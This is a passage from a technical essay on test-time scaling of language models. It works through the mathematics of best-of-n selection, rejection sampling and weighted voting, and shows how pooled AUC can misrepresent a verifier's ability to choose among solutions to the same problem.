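with positive weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and numbers xᵢ no larger than 1. Verifier A has a single term with x = 0.82, and C has one with x = 0.91. B has two, x = 0.42 with weight 0.31 and x = 1 with weight 0.69. Powers of numbers below 1 shrink towards zero, so those terms are errors that more samples will remove. A term with x = 1 never shrinks, and it is the reason B stops improving.

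Cobbe and colleagues observed that accuracy fell beyond 400 samples. If the ROC curve had been concave on every problem, accuracy could not have fallen on any of them, so the average could not have fallen either. Unless the fall was noise, solutions with some very high scores must have been less likely to be correct than solutions with slightly lower scores on some problems.

Bell-shaped scores give a simple model of how this can happen. *Tail Competition* considers correct solutions with mean score μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong ones with μ_w and σ_w. If μ_c is larger than μ_w, the AUC is above 0.5 and a second sample helps. But if σ_w is larger than σ_c, the very highest scores belong to wrong solutions, and accuracy eventually goes to zero. The best wrong score catches up with the best correct score at around

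n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

This gives only the rough scale of the peak. Suppose the scores of correct solutions have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of wrong ones have mean 0.

| Standard deviation of wrong solutions' scores | AUC | n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.74 | about 270,000 |
| 1.3 | 0.73 | about 260 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | about 7 |

Extra samples become harmful at n = 270,000 with one verifier and at n = 7 with the other, a difference that can't be predicted from their AUCs, which are 0.03 apart.

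### Predicting large n from small n

Dorner and colleagues prove that, in general, best-of-n accuracy with 1,000 samples can't be predicted from measurements up to n = 8. For any verifier whose accuracy levels off below 100%, any n and any margin of error, however small, there are two other verifiers that match its accuracy within that margin up to that n. As n grows further, the accuracy of one goes to 100% and the accuracy of the other goes to zero.

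The proof changes only a tiny piece of the ROC curve at the far left. For example, Verifier B could be changed in two ways, so that either 1% of correct solutions or 1% of wrong solutions score above everything else.

| Verifier | AUC | n = 2 | n = 8 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, with 1% of correct solutions on top | 0.802 | 42.7% | 52.6% | 64.1% | 97.6% |
| B | 0.800 | 42.6% | 51.7% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
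| B, with 1% of wrong solutions on top | 0.795 | 42.4% | 49.4% | 25.9% | 0.0% |

The three verifiers are within 0.3 points of one another at n = 2, but at n = 100 the last one does worse than no selection.

If the ROC curve is concave, best-of-n accuracy can't fall as n grows, so the accuracy already reached is a lower bound. Concavity doesn't give a useful upper bound, because a small group of correct solutions can still have the highest scores and noticeably raise accuracy only at large n.

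These statements concern what is possible, and forecasts over a modest range can still work. Iyengar used two to six attempts per task to predict a coding agent's best-of-n accuracy for n up to 16. A power law fitted to the early results was off by 1.6 points on average. Estimating the score distributions and putting them into the exact formula did worse, with an error of 3.3 points, presumably because so few attempts give little information about the highest scores.

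The power-law fit failed over a longer range. This test used a simulated verifier that accepts or rejects each solution, and forecast accuracy at up to 8,192 samples from 32. The power law was off by 7.6 points and Iyengar's formula-based method by 1.9. The power law kept rising after the real accuracy had levelled off. Iyengar's formula includes this ceiling, and an accept-or-reject verifier has only two error rates to estimate.

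*Tail Competition* proposes a way to stop in time without labels. The method fits two bell curves to the scores of the sampled solutions, treats the one with the higher mean as the correct solutions, and stops at the estimated n* if the other is wider. This is sensible if the scores are bell-shaped. But the fit depends mostly on the many scores in the middle, and the 1% of solutions that determine the result in the table above would barely affect it.

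### Sampling until a solution passes

Best-of-n always draws n solutions, even if the first one is excellent. Rejection sampling instead sets a threshold, draws solutions one at a time and returns the first that scores above it. A sample passes with probability πT + (1 − π)F, so the average number of samples is

m = 1 / (πT + (1 − π)F),

and the returned solution is correct with probability

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F) = m·π·T.

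Raising the threshold makes m larger. If the curve is concave, it also never lowers the accuracy.

With verifier A, a threshold just above the highest-scoring wrong solution gives T = 0.6 and F = 0. Rejection sampling is then always right and needs 5.6 samples on average, while best-of-6 is right 74.0% of the time. With verifier B, a threshold that accepts the whole upper group lets rejection sampling reach the accuracy ceiling of 51.7% with 1.7 samples on average, while best-of-2 reaches 42.6%.

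Rejection sampling does better than best-of-n because it stops when it finds a good solution early, which leaves more samples for runs where one takes longer to appear. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling with an average of n samples is at least as accurate as best-of-n. The abstract of their August 2026 revision states the concavity condition explicitly, which the earlier abstract didn't. The advantage disappears as the number of samples grows, because the accuracy of both methods approaches the same limit. If B can't separate the correct solutions in its upper group from the wrong ones, choosing when to stop doesn't fix that.

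It also has practical drawbacks. The user controls the cost only indirectly, through the threshold, and drawing one solution at a time is slower than drawing many in parallel. On a problem that the generator can't solve, the search ends only when a wrong solution passes. A cap of N samples prevents endless searches, but then some problems get no answer. With a cap, the accuracy is

m·π·T × [1 − (1 − 1/m)^N],

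which is the accuracy without a cap times the chance that something passes in time. With verifier C and a threshold above all wrong solutions, a cap of 25 leaves 9.5% of runs without an answer. Iyengar derives the same expression for choosing at random among the accepted solutions in a batch of N.

This expression never falls as N grows, whereas Stroebl (2026), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, reports that the best number of attempts is often below 10 when unit tests are used to verify code. The results differ because Stroebl counts a wrong answer as worse than no answer. Further attempts mostly add answers on problems that the generator rarely solves, and many of these are wrong.

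Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, study the same procedure, which they call "accept-if-correct", but they limit how far the output may depart from what the generator would normally write. Returning only solutions that pass makes each of them m times as likely as before, which exceeds any limit below m. Their own version of rejection sampling stays within the limit by sometimes returning a solution that failed the check. They find that rejection methods suit strict limits and best-of-n methods loose ones. Someone who only wants the right answer to a math problem has no reason to impose such a limit, so this finding doesn't count against Dorner and colleagues' comparison.

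The ceiling may also matter for training. Reinforcement learning can use a verifier's accept-or-reject verdict as the reward, usually with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Dorner and colleagues show that as the penalty goes to zero, the best possible policy produces solutions with the same probabilities as rejection sampling. A model trained perfectly against verifier B would then be right only 51.7% of the time on this problem, at the strictest threshold or any other that accepts only the upper group.

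### Tests on GSM8K and MATH-500

Dorner and colleagues checked the formulas on individual GSM8K questions. They picked early questions in the test set that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, got wrong in a trial run. Small Qwen3 and Llama models then wrote 1,000 responses to each question. The verifiers were Qwen3 and Llama models with no special training, prompted to reason through each response and then rate its correctness from 0 to 10. Some experiments averaged five ratings to get finer scores.

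They estimated π and the ROC curve from the 1,000 scored responses and used these estimates to calculate the expected accuracy for each n. They then simulated best-of-n and rejection sampling by drawing repeatedly from the same responses. The calculated and simulated accuracies agreed closely. In one of the harder cases for the theory, where the ROC curve wasn't concave, they were still within one percentage point of each other.

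The curve and the simulations came from the same responses, so their agreement mainly confirms that the mathematics is right and that ties cause no trouble. It doesn't show how well a curve from one set of responses predicts accuracy on another, which is a serious question for large n. Llama-3.2-3B was right 6.7% of the time on one question, so about 933 of its 1,000 responses were wrong, and the smallest nonzero false positive rate measurable from them is about 0.1%. Accuracy with several thousand samples depends on the part of the curve below that rate. The public code, socialfoundations' *LLM Test-Time Scaling*, includes 10,000 responses to each of two questions, which makes the resolution ten times finer.

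On one question with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, accuracy at small n did not predict accuracy at larger n. Verifiers of different sizes gave almost the same best-of-n accuracy up to n = 3 and then diverged. Their ROC curves were similar in the top right corner but had different slopes near the origin.

Rejection sampling beat best-of-n at the same average number of samples on the individual questions, including one where the verifier's ROC curve was partly non-concave. So concavity is sufficient for the advantage but not necessary.

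Dorner and colleagues then ran both methods on the full GSM8K test set and on MATH-500, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as verifiers. They capped rejection sampling at 25 samples and counted a missing answer as wrong. On both datasets, rejection sampling was more accurate for the same average number of samples, but best-of-n caught up as that number grew. On GSM8K, the two verifiers performed equally well with few samples and differed clearly only with more.

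## Weighted voting and the size of the scores

Best-of-n accuracy on a problem depends only on the generator's base accuracy and the verifier's ROC curve. The accuracy of weighted voting also depends on the size of the scores and on which wrong solutions share a final answer.

### The winner with many samples

Let f_a be the share of the generator's samples that end in answer a, and m_a the mean score of those samples. Among n samples, about n·f_a end in a, and their scores add up to about n·f_a·m_a. The factor n is the same for every answer, so with enough samples weighted voting returns

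argmax over a of f_a · m_a.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, prove this limit and show that expected accuracy approaches it exponentially fast as n grows. With positive scores, the correct answer c beats a wrong answer w if

m_c / m_w > f_w / f_c.

If the wrong answer is twice as common as the correct one, weighted voting picks the correct answer only when correct solutions have a mean score more than twice as high. Majority voting is the special case in which every answer has the same mean score.

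Wu and colleagues remark informally that weighted voting has a higher accuracy limit than majority voting as long as correct solutions score higher on average. This is usually true, but not always, although weighted voting consistently did better in their experiments. Suppose 40% of samples are correct and score 0.6, 28% share a wrong answer and score 0.9, and the other 32% have various wrong answers and score 0.1. Wrong solutions average 0.47, and the AUC is 0.53, slightly above one half. Majority voting returns the correct answer, but weighted voting returns the wrong one, with a total weight of 0.252 against 0.240. Weighted voting is guaranteed to be right whenever majority voting is if the correct answer has a higher mean score than each wrong answer separately.

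### A perfect AUC and a wrong vote

Weighted voting can return a wrong answer even when the verifier's AUC is perfect. Suppose 30% of samples end in the correct answer, 40% share one wrong answer, and 30% scatter over many others. A verifier gives every correct solution 0.51 and every wrong one 0.50. Its AUC is 1, and best-of-n succeeds whenever the samples include a correct solution. But the weighted vote gives the correct answer 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.153 and the most common wrong answer 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.200, so it returns the wrong answer. For the correct answer to win, the ratio of the correct score to the wrong score would have to exceed 4/3, and here it is only 1.02.

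When the verifier's scores are this close together, they do little more than break ties in the weighted vote. With 100 samples, best-of-n selection is almost certain to be right, but the weighted vote is right about 13% of the time, when the correct answer gets at least as many votes as the popular wrong one.

Raising every score to the 20th power keeps the order the same, so the AUC is still 1 and best-of-n still picks the same solution. But the ratio of the scores becomes 1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49, which is more than 4/3, so the weighted vote now returns the correct answer. Subtracting 0.49 from every score also works, since it leaves 0.02 and 0.01, a ratio of 2. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the result of the vote, because the ratios stay the same.

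When the exponent is 0, every solution counts equally and the result is majority voting. As the exponent grows, the highest score outweighs all the others combined, and the result approaches best-of-n.

The vote can also succeed with the worst possible AUC. Suppose 40% of samples are correct and score 0.4, while the wrong ones score 0.5 and are spread evenly over 20 answers. Every wrong solution outscores every correct one, so the AUC is 0. But the correct answer wins the weighted vote by 0.16 to 0.015, because each wrong answer has only 3% of the samples. Weighted voting therefore depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, and how good the scores must be depends on how the generator's mistakes cluster.

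### Choosing better weights

*Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the best weights for a simple model of the generator. In this model, the generator reaches the correct answer with probability π and each of the m − 1 wrong answers with probability (1 − π)/(m − 1). Samples are independent, and all answers are equally plausible in advance.

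If a is the correct answer, the solutions that end in a are all correct and the rest are all wrong. Let p⁺(s) and p⁻(s) be the probabilities of the score s among correct and wrong solutions. Each solution ending in a then contributes π·p⁺(s) to the probability of the observed samples, and each of the others contributes p⁻(s)·(1 − π)/(m − 1). Dividing by the product that treats every solution as wrong, which is the same whichever answer is correct, and taking logarithms leaves a sum over the solutions that end in a. Each has the weight

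w(s) = log[p⁺(s)/p⁻(s)] + log[π(m − 1)/(1 − π)].

The ratio in the first term is the slope of the ROC curve at that score. The full curve therefore contains information about how large the weights should be, which the area under it doesn't. Rescaling the scores doesn't change this ratio, so it doesn't affect a vote with these ideal weights. For the verifier that scores correct solutions 0.51 and incorrect ones 0.50, the ratio is infinite at 0.51, so a single correct solution decides the vote.

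The weight can be negative, which means that a bad solution counts against its answer. Kuang and colleagues approximate the rule with

w(s) = logit(s) − logit(b), where logit(s) = log[s/(1 − s)],

and choose b using problems with known answers. Solutions that score below b get negative weights. The four solutions to Beth's problem had scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 for the answer 3, and 0.9 for the answer 6. Adding up the raw scores favoured 3, by 1.1 to 0.9. With b = 0.5, the totals are −1.66 for 3 and 2.20 for 6, so the correct answer wins.

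Kuang and colleagues tested several process reward models (PRMs) on MATH problems. They used 32 solutions per problem and chose b using 1,000 problems. The averages below cover five generators.

| PRM | Majority voting | Best-of-32 | Raw scores as weights | Logit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
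| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 57.1% | 58.9% | 59.7% | 61.5% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 63.3% |

The logit is strictly increasing, so the last two columns use the same ranking of solutions. With the second PRM, rescaling alone added 3.2 points to the accuracy of the vote, and it couldn't have changed the PRM's AUC. Weighted voting with raw scores isn't always better than best-of-n. In the table, it was a point less accurate with Qwen-PRM-7B, the PRM that was best at selection.

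The derivation assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely, so it leaves out the important case of a generator that repeats a mistake. If a generator makes the same mistake 40% of the time, the repetitions look like independent support for the wrong answer. The ideal weights also vary a lot from problem to problem. When Kuang and colleagues estimated the formula's terms directly, the estimate of π was off by more than 0.2 on average for most PRMs, and this version usually did worse than the simple logit rule.

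### A few wrong solutions with very high scores

In the earlier example, where one sample in 1,000 was a wrong solution that outscored every correct one, best-of-3,200 nearly always failed. In a weighted vote, such a solution adds only its own score to the total for its answer. Suppose these solutions score 0.99, and 30% of samples are correct with a mean score of 0.6. Among 3,200 samples, there are about three of the high-scoring wrong solutions. Even if they all share an answer, they add only about 3 to its total, while the correct answer's total is about 576.

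This protection requires a limit on how much one solution can count. Raising scores to the 20th power fixed the vote when correct solutions scored 0.51 and the popular wrong answer's solutions scored 0.50, but it would make a wrong solution that scores 0.99 count as much as more than half a million correct ones. Even 15, the smallest whole exponent that fixes the vote, makes that solution count as much as about 21,000 correct ones. Counting every score above 0.505 as 1 and the rest as 0 solves both problems in this example. The correct answer gets votes from 30% of the samples, the popular wrong answer gets none, and the rare high-scoring solutions contribute 0.1%.

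Weighted voting also doesn't help if a common mistake gets high scores, since the wrong answer then has a large total score. It can hurt when the correct answer is rare. Suppose 1% of samples are correct and 40% share a wrong answer. Even if every correct solution scores 1, the correct answer wins the vote only if the wrong answer's mean score is below 0.025. Best-of-n succeeds if any one of the correct solutions gets the highest score.

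A related proof in *Best-of-Majority* (2025) shows that when answers can earn partial credit, weighted voting can select a half-right answer over the fully right one even if every reward is accurate. For any increasing function w that converts rewards to weights, with w(½) above zero, the half-right answer gets twice the total weight of the fully right one if it is 2w(1)/w(½) times as common. This can't happen when answers are either right or wrong and a perfectly accurate verifier gives wrong solutions a weight of zero.

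### How weighted voting does in experiments

Uesato and colleagues found that weighted voting beat best-of-n by about one percentage point on GSM8K, and by slightly more when they had also trained the generator with reinforcement learning. They point out that voting is less general because it relies on exact matches between answers. Matching is easy on GSM8K, where every answer is a whole number. On other problems, a program has to treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer, and a proof may have no short answer to match.

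How much weighted voting gains over majority voting depends on the scorer. In *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026), weighting 64 solutions by a PRM's scores changed accuracy by −0.7 to +2.5 points across two generators and three tests. A small network that scored the same solutions from the generator's internal activations did better, with gains of 1.1 to 6.7 points.

A scorer that does poorly in best-of-n can still be useful for weighting votes. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) compares scorers trained with different losses, averaging results over three generators. Two of them, including the one trained with cross-entropy, did worse than majority voting when used alone but beat it when their scores weighted the votes. With weighted voting, the cross-entropy scorer did best. The choice of selection rule can therefore change which verifier looks best, and a measure based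 only on the order of the scores would miss part of the reason, because weighted voting also depends on their size.

Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, train one model both to solve problems and to verify solutions. Their method, RL^V, uses the solutions that the model writes during reinforcement learning, whose final answers the training has already checked. From these it learns to give a "Yes" or "No" verdict, like the verifiers in *Generative Verifiers*. The combined objective is

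J = J_RL + λ·J_verify,

where J_RL is the usual reinforcement learning objective, J_verify is the average log probability of the right verdict, and λ sets the balance. The score of a solution is again the probability of "Yes".

On AIME 2024, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes short solutions, weighted voting beat both majority voting and best-of-n with 8 or more samples. The result is unclear for a model that writes long solutions, because Sareen and colleagues report the same pattern in the main text but list best-of-n as the best strategy in an appendix. When the same kind of model was prompted to judge its own solutions without verification training, best-of-n did poorly and both majority and weighted voting did much better, as one would expect if votes make up for a weak verifier.

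In joint training with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, increasing λ raised the accuracy of the verdicts from about 50% to 80% but lowered the accuracy of single solutions from about 54% to 35%. With another algorithm, Leave-One-Out PPO, the model solved problems best at a λ of around 1, where its verdicts were also good.

Sareen and colleagues train the verifier on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, which can change a weighted vote even though it doesn't affect AUC or best-of-n. If only a tenth of the original solutions are correct, an ideal verifier trained this way gives a score of 0.9 to a solution with a 50% chance of being correct, and 0.5 to one with a 10% chance. If the weights were the actual probabilities of being correct, the first solution would count five times as much as the second, but with these scores it counts only 1.8 times as much.

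### Discounting answers with little support

A rule can average the scores for each answer instead of adding them, and subtract a penalty if few solutions support that answer. *Weak Discriminative Verification Enables Strong Test-time Scaling*, an early draft of work by Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, includes an AIME 2024 problem whose correct answer is 113. Majority voting returned 115, and the highest-scoring solution gave 250. Discounting the scores of poorly supported answers gave 113.

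The later version, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, uses a slightly different penalty. If n_a of the N solutions end in answer a and their mean score is m_a, the rule returns

argmax over a of m_a − α·ln N/(n_a + 1).

They set α to 0.5 after trying a range of values on separate problems. The rule comes from Shi and Jin, who used α = 0.1 with Heimdall, a stronger verifier that writes out its checks.

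With N = 32 and α = 0.5, an answer with one supporting solution loses 0.87, so even a score of 0.99 falls to 0.12. The penalty shrinks quickly as support grows, so the rule favours common answers less than weighted voting does. If 12 solutions with a mean score of 0.60 support one answer and 18 with a mean of 0.45 support another, weighted voting selects the second by 8.1 to 7.2, while the penalty rule selects the first by 0.47 to 0.36.

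At very large N, the penalty becomes negligible for any answer with a fixed share of the samples, so the rule selects the answer with the highest mean score, regardless of its frequency. With scores of 0.51 and 0.50, the rule would start to select the correct answer at about 220 samples. But it protects less well than weighted voting against the wrong solutions that score 0.99 if they all share an answer. Although these solutions make up only one sample in 1,000, their answer would overtake a correct answer with a mean score of 0.6 at about 11,000 samples.

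The verifier has 1.5 billion parameters and scores each solution in a single pass. To train it, Montgomery and colleagues collected solutions to 32,000 math problems, one per problem from each of ten language models, and labelled them by final answer. They discarded problems that all ten models got right or all ten got wrong, which left 11,420 problems. The loss is the pairwise logistic loss plus a small term that pulls the scores towards zero. This term fixes the level of the scores, which matters for weighted voting but not for best-of-n. The verifier's input includes only the final write-up of each solution, because including the long reasoning before it made every selection rule less accurate.

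They tested the rules on solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. LiveBench Math is a collection of math questions, and GPQA is a science test.

| Method, 32 solutions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority voting | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted voting | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
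| Penalty rule | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

On all three math tests, the same scores do worse than majority voting when used for best-of-n and better when combined with votes. As N grew, best-of-n stopped improving and even declined, while the two combined rules stayed ahead of majority voting. The penalty rule and weighted voting perform too similarly to tell which is better. Even the gains over majority voting on AIME are modest, since 2.5 points is less than one problem out of the 30 set each year. The reported margins of error, about half a point, reflect variation from repeatedly drawing solutions from the same pool, not from the choice of problems.

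Generating 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem took about 2.0 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, and scoring them added 2.0%. On a single H100, a high-end AI chip, generation took 1,434 seconds and scoring took 1.66 seconds. Checking each solution twice with Heimdall took 3,424 seconds. For the same total time, the small verifier with votes was up to 15.3 points more accurate on AIME 2025, because nearly all the time went into generating more solutions. Heimdall with two checks per solution was the better choice above about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, slightly more than it takes to generate 32 solutions, because by then more solutions helped little.

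## AUC pooled over problems and AUC within a problem

Best-of-n compares solutions to one problem at a time, but most published AUCs, including the ones for the Multi-Sequence Verifier, are pooled over all test problems. Most of the pairs in a pooled AUC consist of a correct solution to one problem and a wrong solution to another, and a verifier can rank these pairs correctly just by recognising which problems are easy.

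### Two problems with ten solutions each

The verifier in the earlier example lowers its cross-entropy by giving every solution a score equal to the generator's accuracy on the problem, 0.9 for an easy problem and 0.1 for a hard one, so its scores depend only on the problem. If each problem has ten solutions, with 9 correct on the easy problem and 1 correct on the hard one, pooling the two problems gives 100 pairs of a correct and a wrong solution.

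| Correct solution to | Wrong solution to | Pairs | Ranked correctly (ties as half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 81 | 81 |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 1 | 0 |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 9 | 4.5 |
| All | All | 100 | 90 |

The pooled AUC is 0.90. Within each problem all the scores are tied, so the within-problem AUC is 0.5 and best-of-n picks at random. Best-of-n is right 90% of the time on the easy problem and 10% on the hard one, which averages to 50%, the same as for a single sample. With the pooled figures, π = 0.5 and AUC = 0.90, the best-of-two formula gives 70% instead.

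*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reports these same numbers in real data. A coding agent attempted two tasks from Django, a Python web framework, ten times each, and solved one nine times and the other once.

A scorer can also select well despite a low pooled AUC. Suppose another scorer gives correct solutions 0.4 and wrong ones 0.3 on the easy problem, and 0.9 and 0.8 on the hard one. Best-of-10 succeeds on both problems, but the pooled AUC is only 0.19, because 81 of the 100 pairs compare a correct solution to the easy problem with a wrong solution to the hard one, which scores higher. A verifier trained with a pairwise loss could produce scores like these, since that loss doesn't determine the overall level of scores for each problem.

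Pooled AUC is therefore far higher for the useless scorer than for the perfect one. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns of the same reversal when researchers pool parts of a benchmark that differ in difficulty. It relates this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

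### The share of pairs from the same problem

Pooled AUC is an average over pairs, so it splits exactly into two parts:

pooled AUC = λ · within + (1 − λ) · between,

where λ is the share of pairs in which both solutions belong to the same problem, and "within" and "between" are the AUCs over same-problem and different-problem pairs. If problem q has c_q correct and w_q wrong solutions,

λ = Σ c_q·w_q / (Σ c_q · Σ w_q).

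In the example, λ = 18/100 = 0.18. The scorer ranks 81 of the 82 different-problem pairs correctly, so the between-problem AUC is 0.988. The pooled AUC is therefore 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

With only two problems, λ is unusually large. For K problems with the same number of solutions each,

λ = (1/K) · mean of π(1 − π) / [π̄(1 − π̄)],

where π is the share of correct solutions to a problem and π̄ is its average over problems. The fraction after 1/K is never above 1, so λ is at most 1/K. On a test of 500 problems, at most 0.2% of the pairs come from the same problem, and drawing more solutions per problem doesn't change this limit. If the within-problem AUC rose from 0.5 to 1 and the between-problem AUC stayed the same, the pooled AUC would rise by at most 0.001. In practice, a verifier that gets better at judging solutions also ranks more of the different-problem pairs correctly,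 so pooled AUC does go up. But the increase looks the same as one from getting better at judging difficulty.

Measurements confirm that nearly all pairs compare different problems. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues found in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) that this was true of 99.05% of pairs on math and science tests. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' data on agents, the share was above 99.93%.

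An outcome reward model can lower its cross-entropy loss by learning how difficult each problem is, as the scorer in the example did. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 verifier models and found that they accepted correct solutions more often on easier problems, but how often they rejected wrong solutions had no systematic relation to difficulty.

### A high pooled AUC after four tokens

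Several papers report predicting from a language model's internal activations whether its solution will be correct, sometimes within the first few tokens, with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.95. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) tested how high an AUC is possible without looking at the solution. The data were 192,315 public solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems. Each solution's score was the fraction of the other solutions to the same problem that were correct. The pooled AUC was 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only two solutions, which limited the score to 0 or 1. On 64 GPQA questions, with 256 solutions each from Llama-3.3-70B, the pooled AUC was 0.917.

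Bulut then rebuilt one of the published probes, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations after the first four tokens of a solution as input. This time, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems. The pooled AUC, calculated on eight solutions per problem, was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. On the 22 problems with enough correct and wrong solutions to compare, the within-problem AUC was 0.496 or 0.515, depending on how the problems were weighted, and neither is distinguishable from 0.5.

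The within-problem AUC stayed near 0.5 at every later point tested, up to 512 tokens into the solution. The pooled AUC fell to 0.586 by token 16 and to about 0.55 from token 32 onwards. Bulut attributes this drop to the activations reflecting the problem statement less as the solution goes on.

The pooled and within-problem figures come from different sets of problems, so the gap between them does not exactly measure the effect of difficulty. But the 22 problems contain 84% of the same-problem pairs in the data, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain the gap.

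Bulut found some information about individual solutions. A separate probe trained for each problem worked well on three of the 22. On two of those, the wrong solutions were a quarter to a sixth as long as the correct ones, because the model had skipped most of the reasoning.

Four tokens are probably too few to tell whether a solution will be correct, so this result is not evidence against outcome reward models, which read the whole solution. But it shows that a pooled AUC of 0.85 is possible without any measurable ability to choose between solutions to the same problem.

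### Scores based on the whole solution

Zhou and colleagues scored complete solutions by the generator's certainty, which is high when its next-token probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens. They tested four measures of certainty with five models on AIME and GPQA. With the measure that compares the most likely token with the twentieth most likely, a correct solution outscored a wrong solution to a different problem 80.1% of the time, but a wrong solution to the same problem only 58.3% of the time. The pooled AUC was 0.799. AUC was higher for solutions to different problems than for solutions to the same problem in all 60 combinations of model, test and measure.

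The gap can be much smaller. Iyengar used data in which a language model scored a coding agent's attempted fixes for 492 real software issues from SWE-Bench Verified, with 22 attempts per issue. The AUC was 0.79 pooled over issues and 0.75 within issues. The model's scores were therefore useful for selecting among attempts at the same issue, although the average score for an issue also correlated with how often the agent solved it (r = 0.59).

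Even this small gap affected forecasts of best-of-n. When Iyengar estimated the score distributions from all problems together, the forecast for best-of-16 was 5.3 percentage points too high. Letting each problem's scores shift up or down reduced the error to 2.4 points. Pooling also distorted a forecast for GPQA, where language models judged each solution and a majority of their verdicts decided whether to accept it. With 64 solutions per question, a forecast using pooled error rates put the gain from using nine verdicts instead of one at 10.0 points. The actual gain was 4.8 points, and a forecast using each question's own error rates put it at 4.6.

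*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* reports pooled and within-problem AUC for programs written by two models. It uses up to ten programs per problem and runs tests to determine which are correct. One experiment trained the same kind of probe on activations from three points.

| Generator | What the model has read or written | Pooled AUC | Within-problem AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
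| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Problem only | 0.891 | 0.514 |
| | Problem and program | 0.895 | 0.620 |
| | Problem, program and a request to judge it | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Problem only | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| | Problem and program | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| | Problem, program and a request to judge it | 0.851 | 0.772 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the pooled AUC is about 0.89 in all three cases, even before any program exists. Before a program exists, the within-problem AUC should be exactly 0.5, so the small deviations are presumably numerical noise. With gpt-oss, the probes with access to the program had lower pooled AUCs than with Qwen3-Coder but were far better at comparing programs for the same problem. Someone who chose probes for best-of-n by pooled AUC alone would therefore choose the wrong ones.

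The advantage of gpt-oss mostly disappeared when the probes judged programs in a language they weren't trained on. In the paper's main comparison under this condition, every method had a within-problem AUC between 0.58 and 0.64, while pooled AUCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.81.

Differences in pooled AUC between methods can also come entirely from problem difficulty. Another experiment, again with a change of programming language, compared methods for predicting whether Qwen3-Coder's own verdict on a program was right. Two newer methods had a pooled AUC of 0.728, and an ordinary probe had 0.668. Within problems, all three had an AUC between 0.616 and 0.618. The newer methods were better at identifying problems where the model's verdicts were unreliable, but no better at identifying which verdicts on a given problem were wrong.

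### Estimating within-problem AUC

Problems whose solutions are all correct or all wrong have no within-problem AUC. Zhou and colleagues could use only 865 of their 1,290 combinations of model and problem. Leaving out the rest does no harm when comparing verifiers on a fixed pool of solutions, since every verifier gets the same result on those problems. But the number of samples affects which problems remain. The chance that n solutions include both kinds is

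1 − πⁿ − (1 − π)ⁿ,

which for π = 0.05 is 40% with 10 solutions and 96% with 64. An evaluation with more samples therefore includes more of the very hard and very easy problems, and its AUC may differ for that reason alone.

The average within-problem AUC also depends on how problems are weighted. With 100 solutions per problem, a problem with 50 correct solutions has 2,500 pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, while a problem with 99 correct solutions has 99. Averaging over pairs therefore gives the first problem about 25 times as much weight as the second, while averaging over problems weights them equally. Zhou and colleagues' certainty measure had a within-problem AUC of 0.615 averaged over problems and 0.583 averaged over pairs.

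The average over pairs is the one that fits the decomposition. For best-of-two, the gain on a problem is π(1 − π)(2·AUC − 1). If every problem has the same number of solutions, the problem's number of pairs is proportional to π(1 − π), so the pair-weighted AUC determines the average gain over the whole test for given values of π. Neither average determines the average gain for larger n.

Another approach is to normalise the scores within each problem before pooling, as the reward-model benchmark PPE does. This removes differences in the average score between problems, but most comparisons are still between solutions to different problems.

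With few solutions per problem, the estimate is very noisy. If a score contains no information and has no ties, the AUC on a problem with c correct and w wrong solutions has a standard deviation of

√[(c + w + 1) / (12·c·w)].

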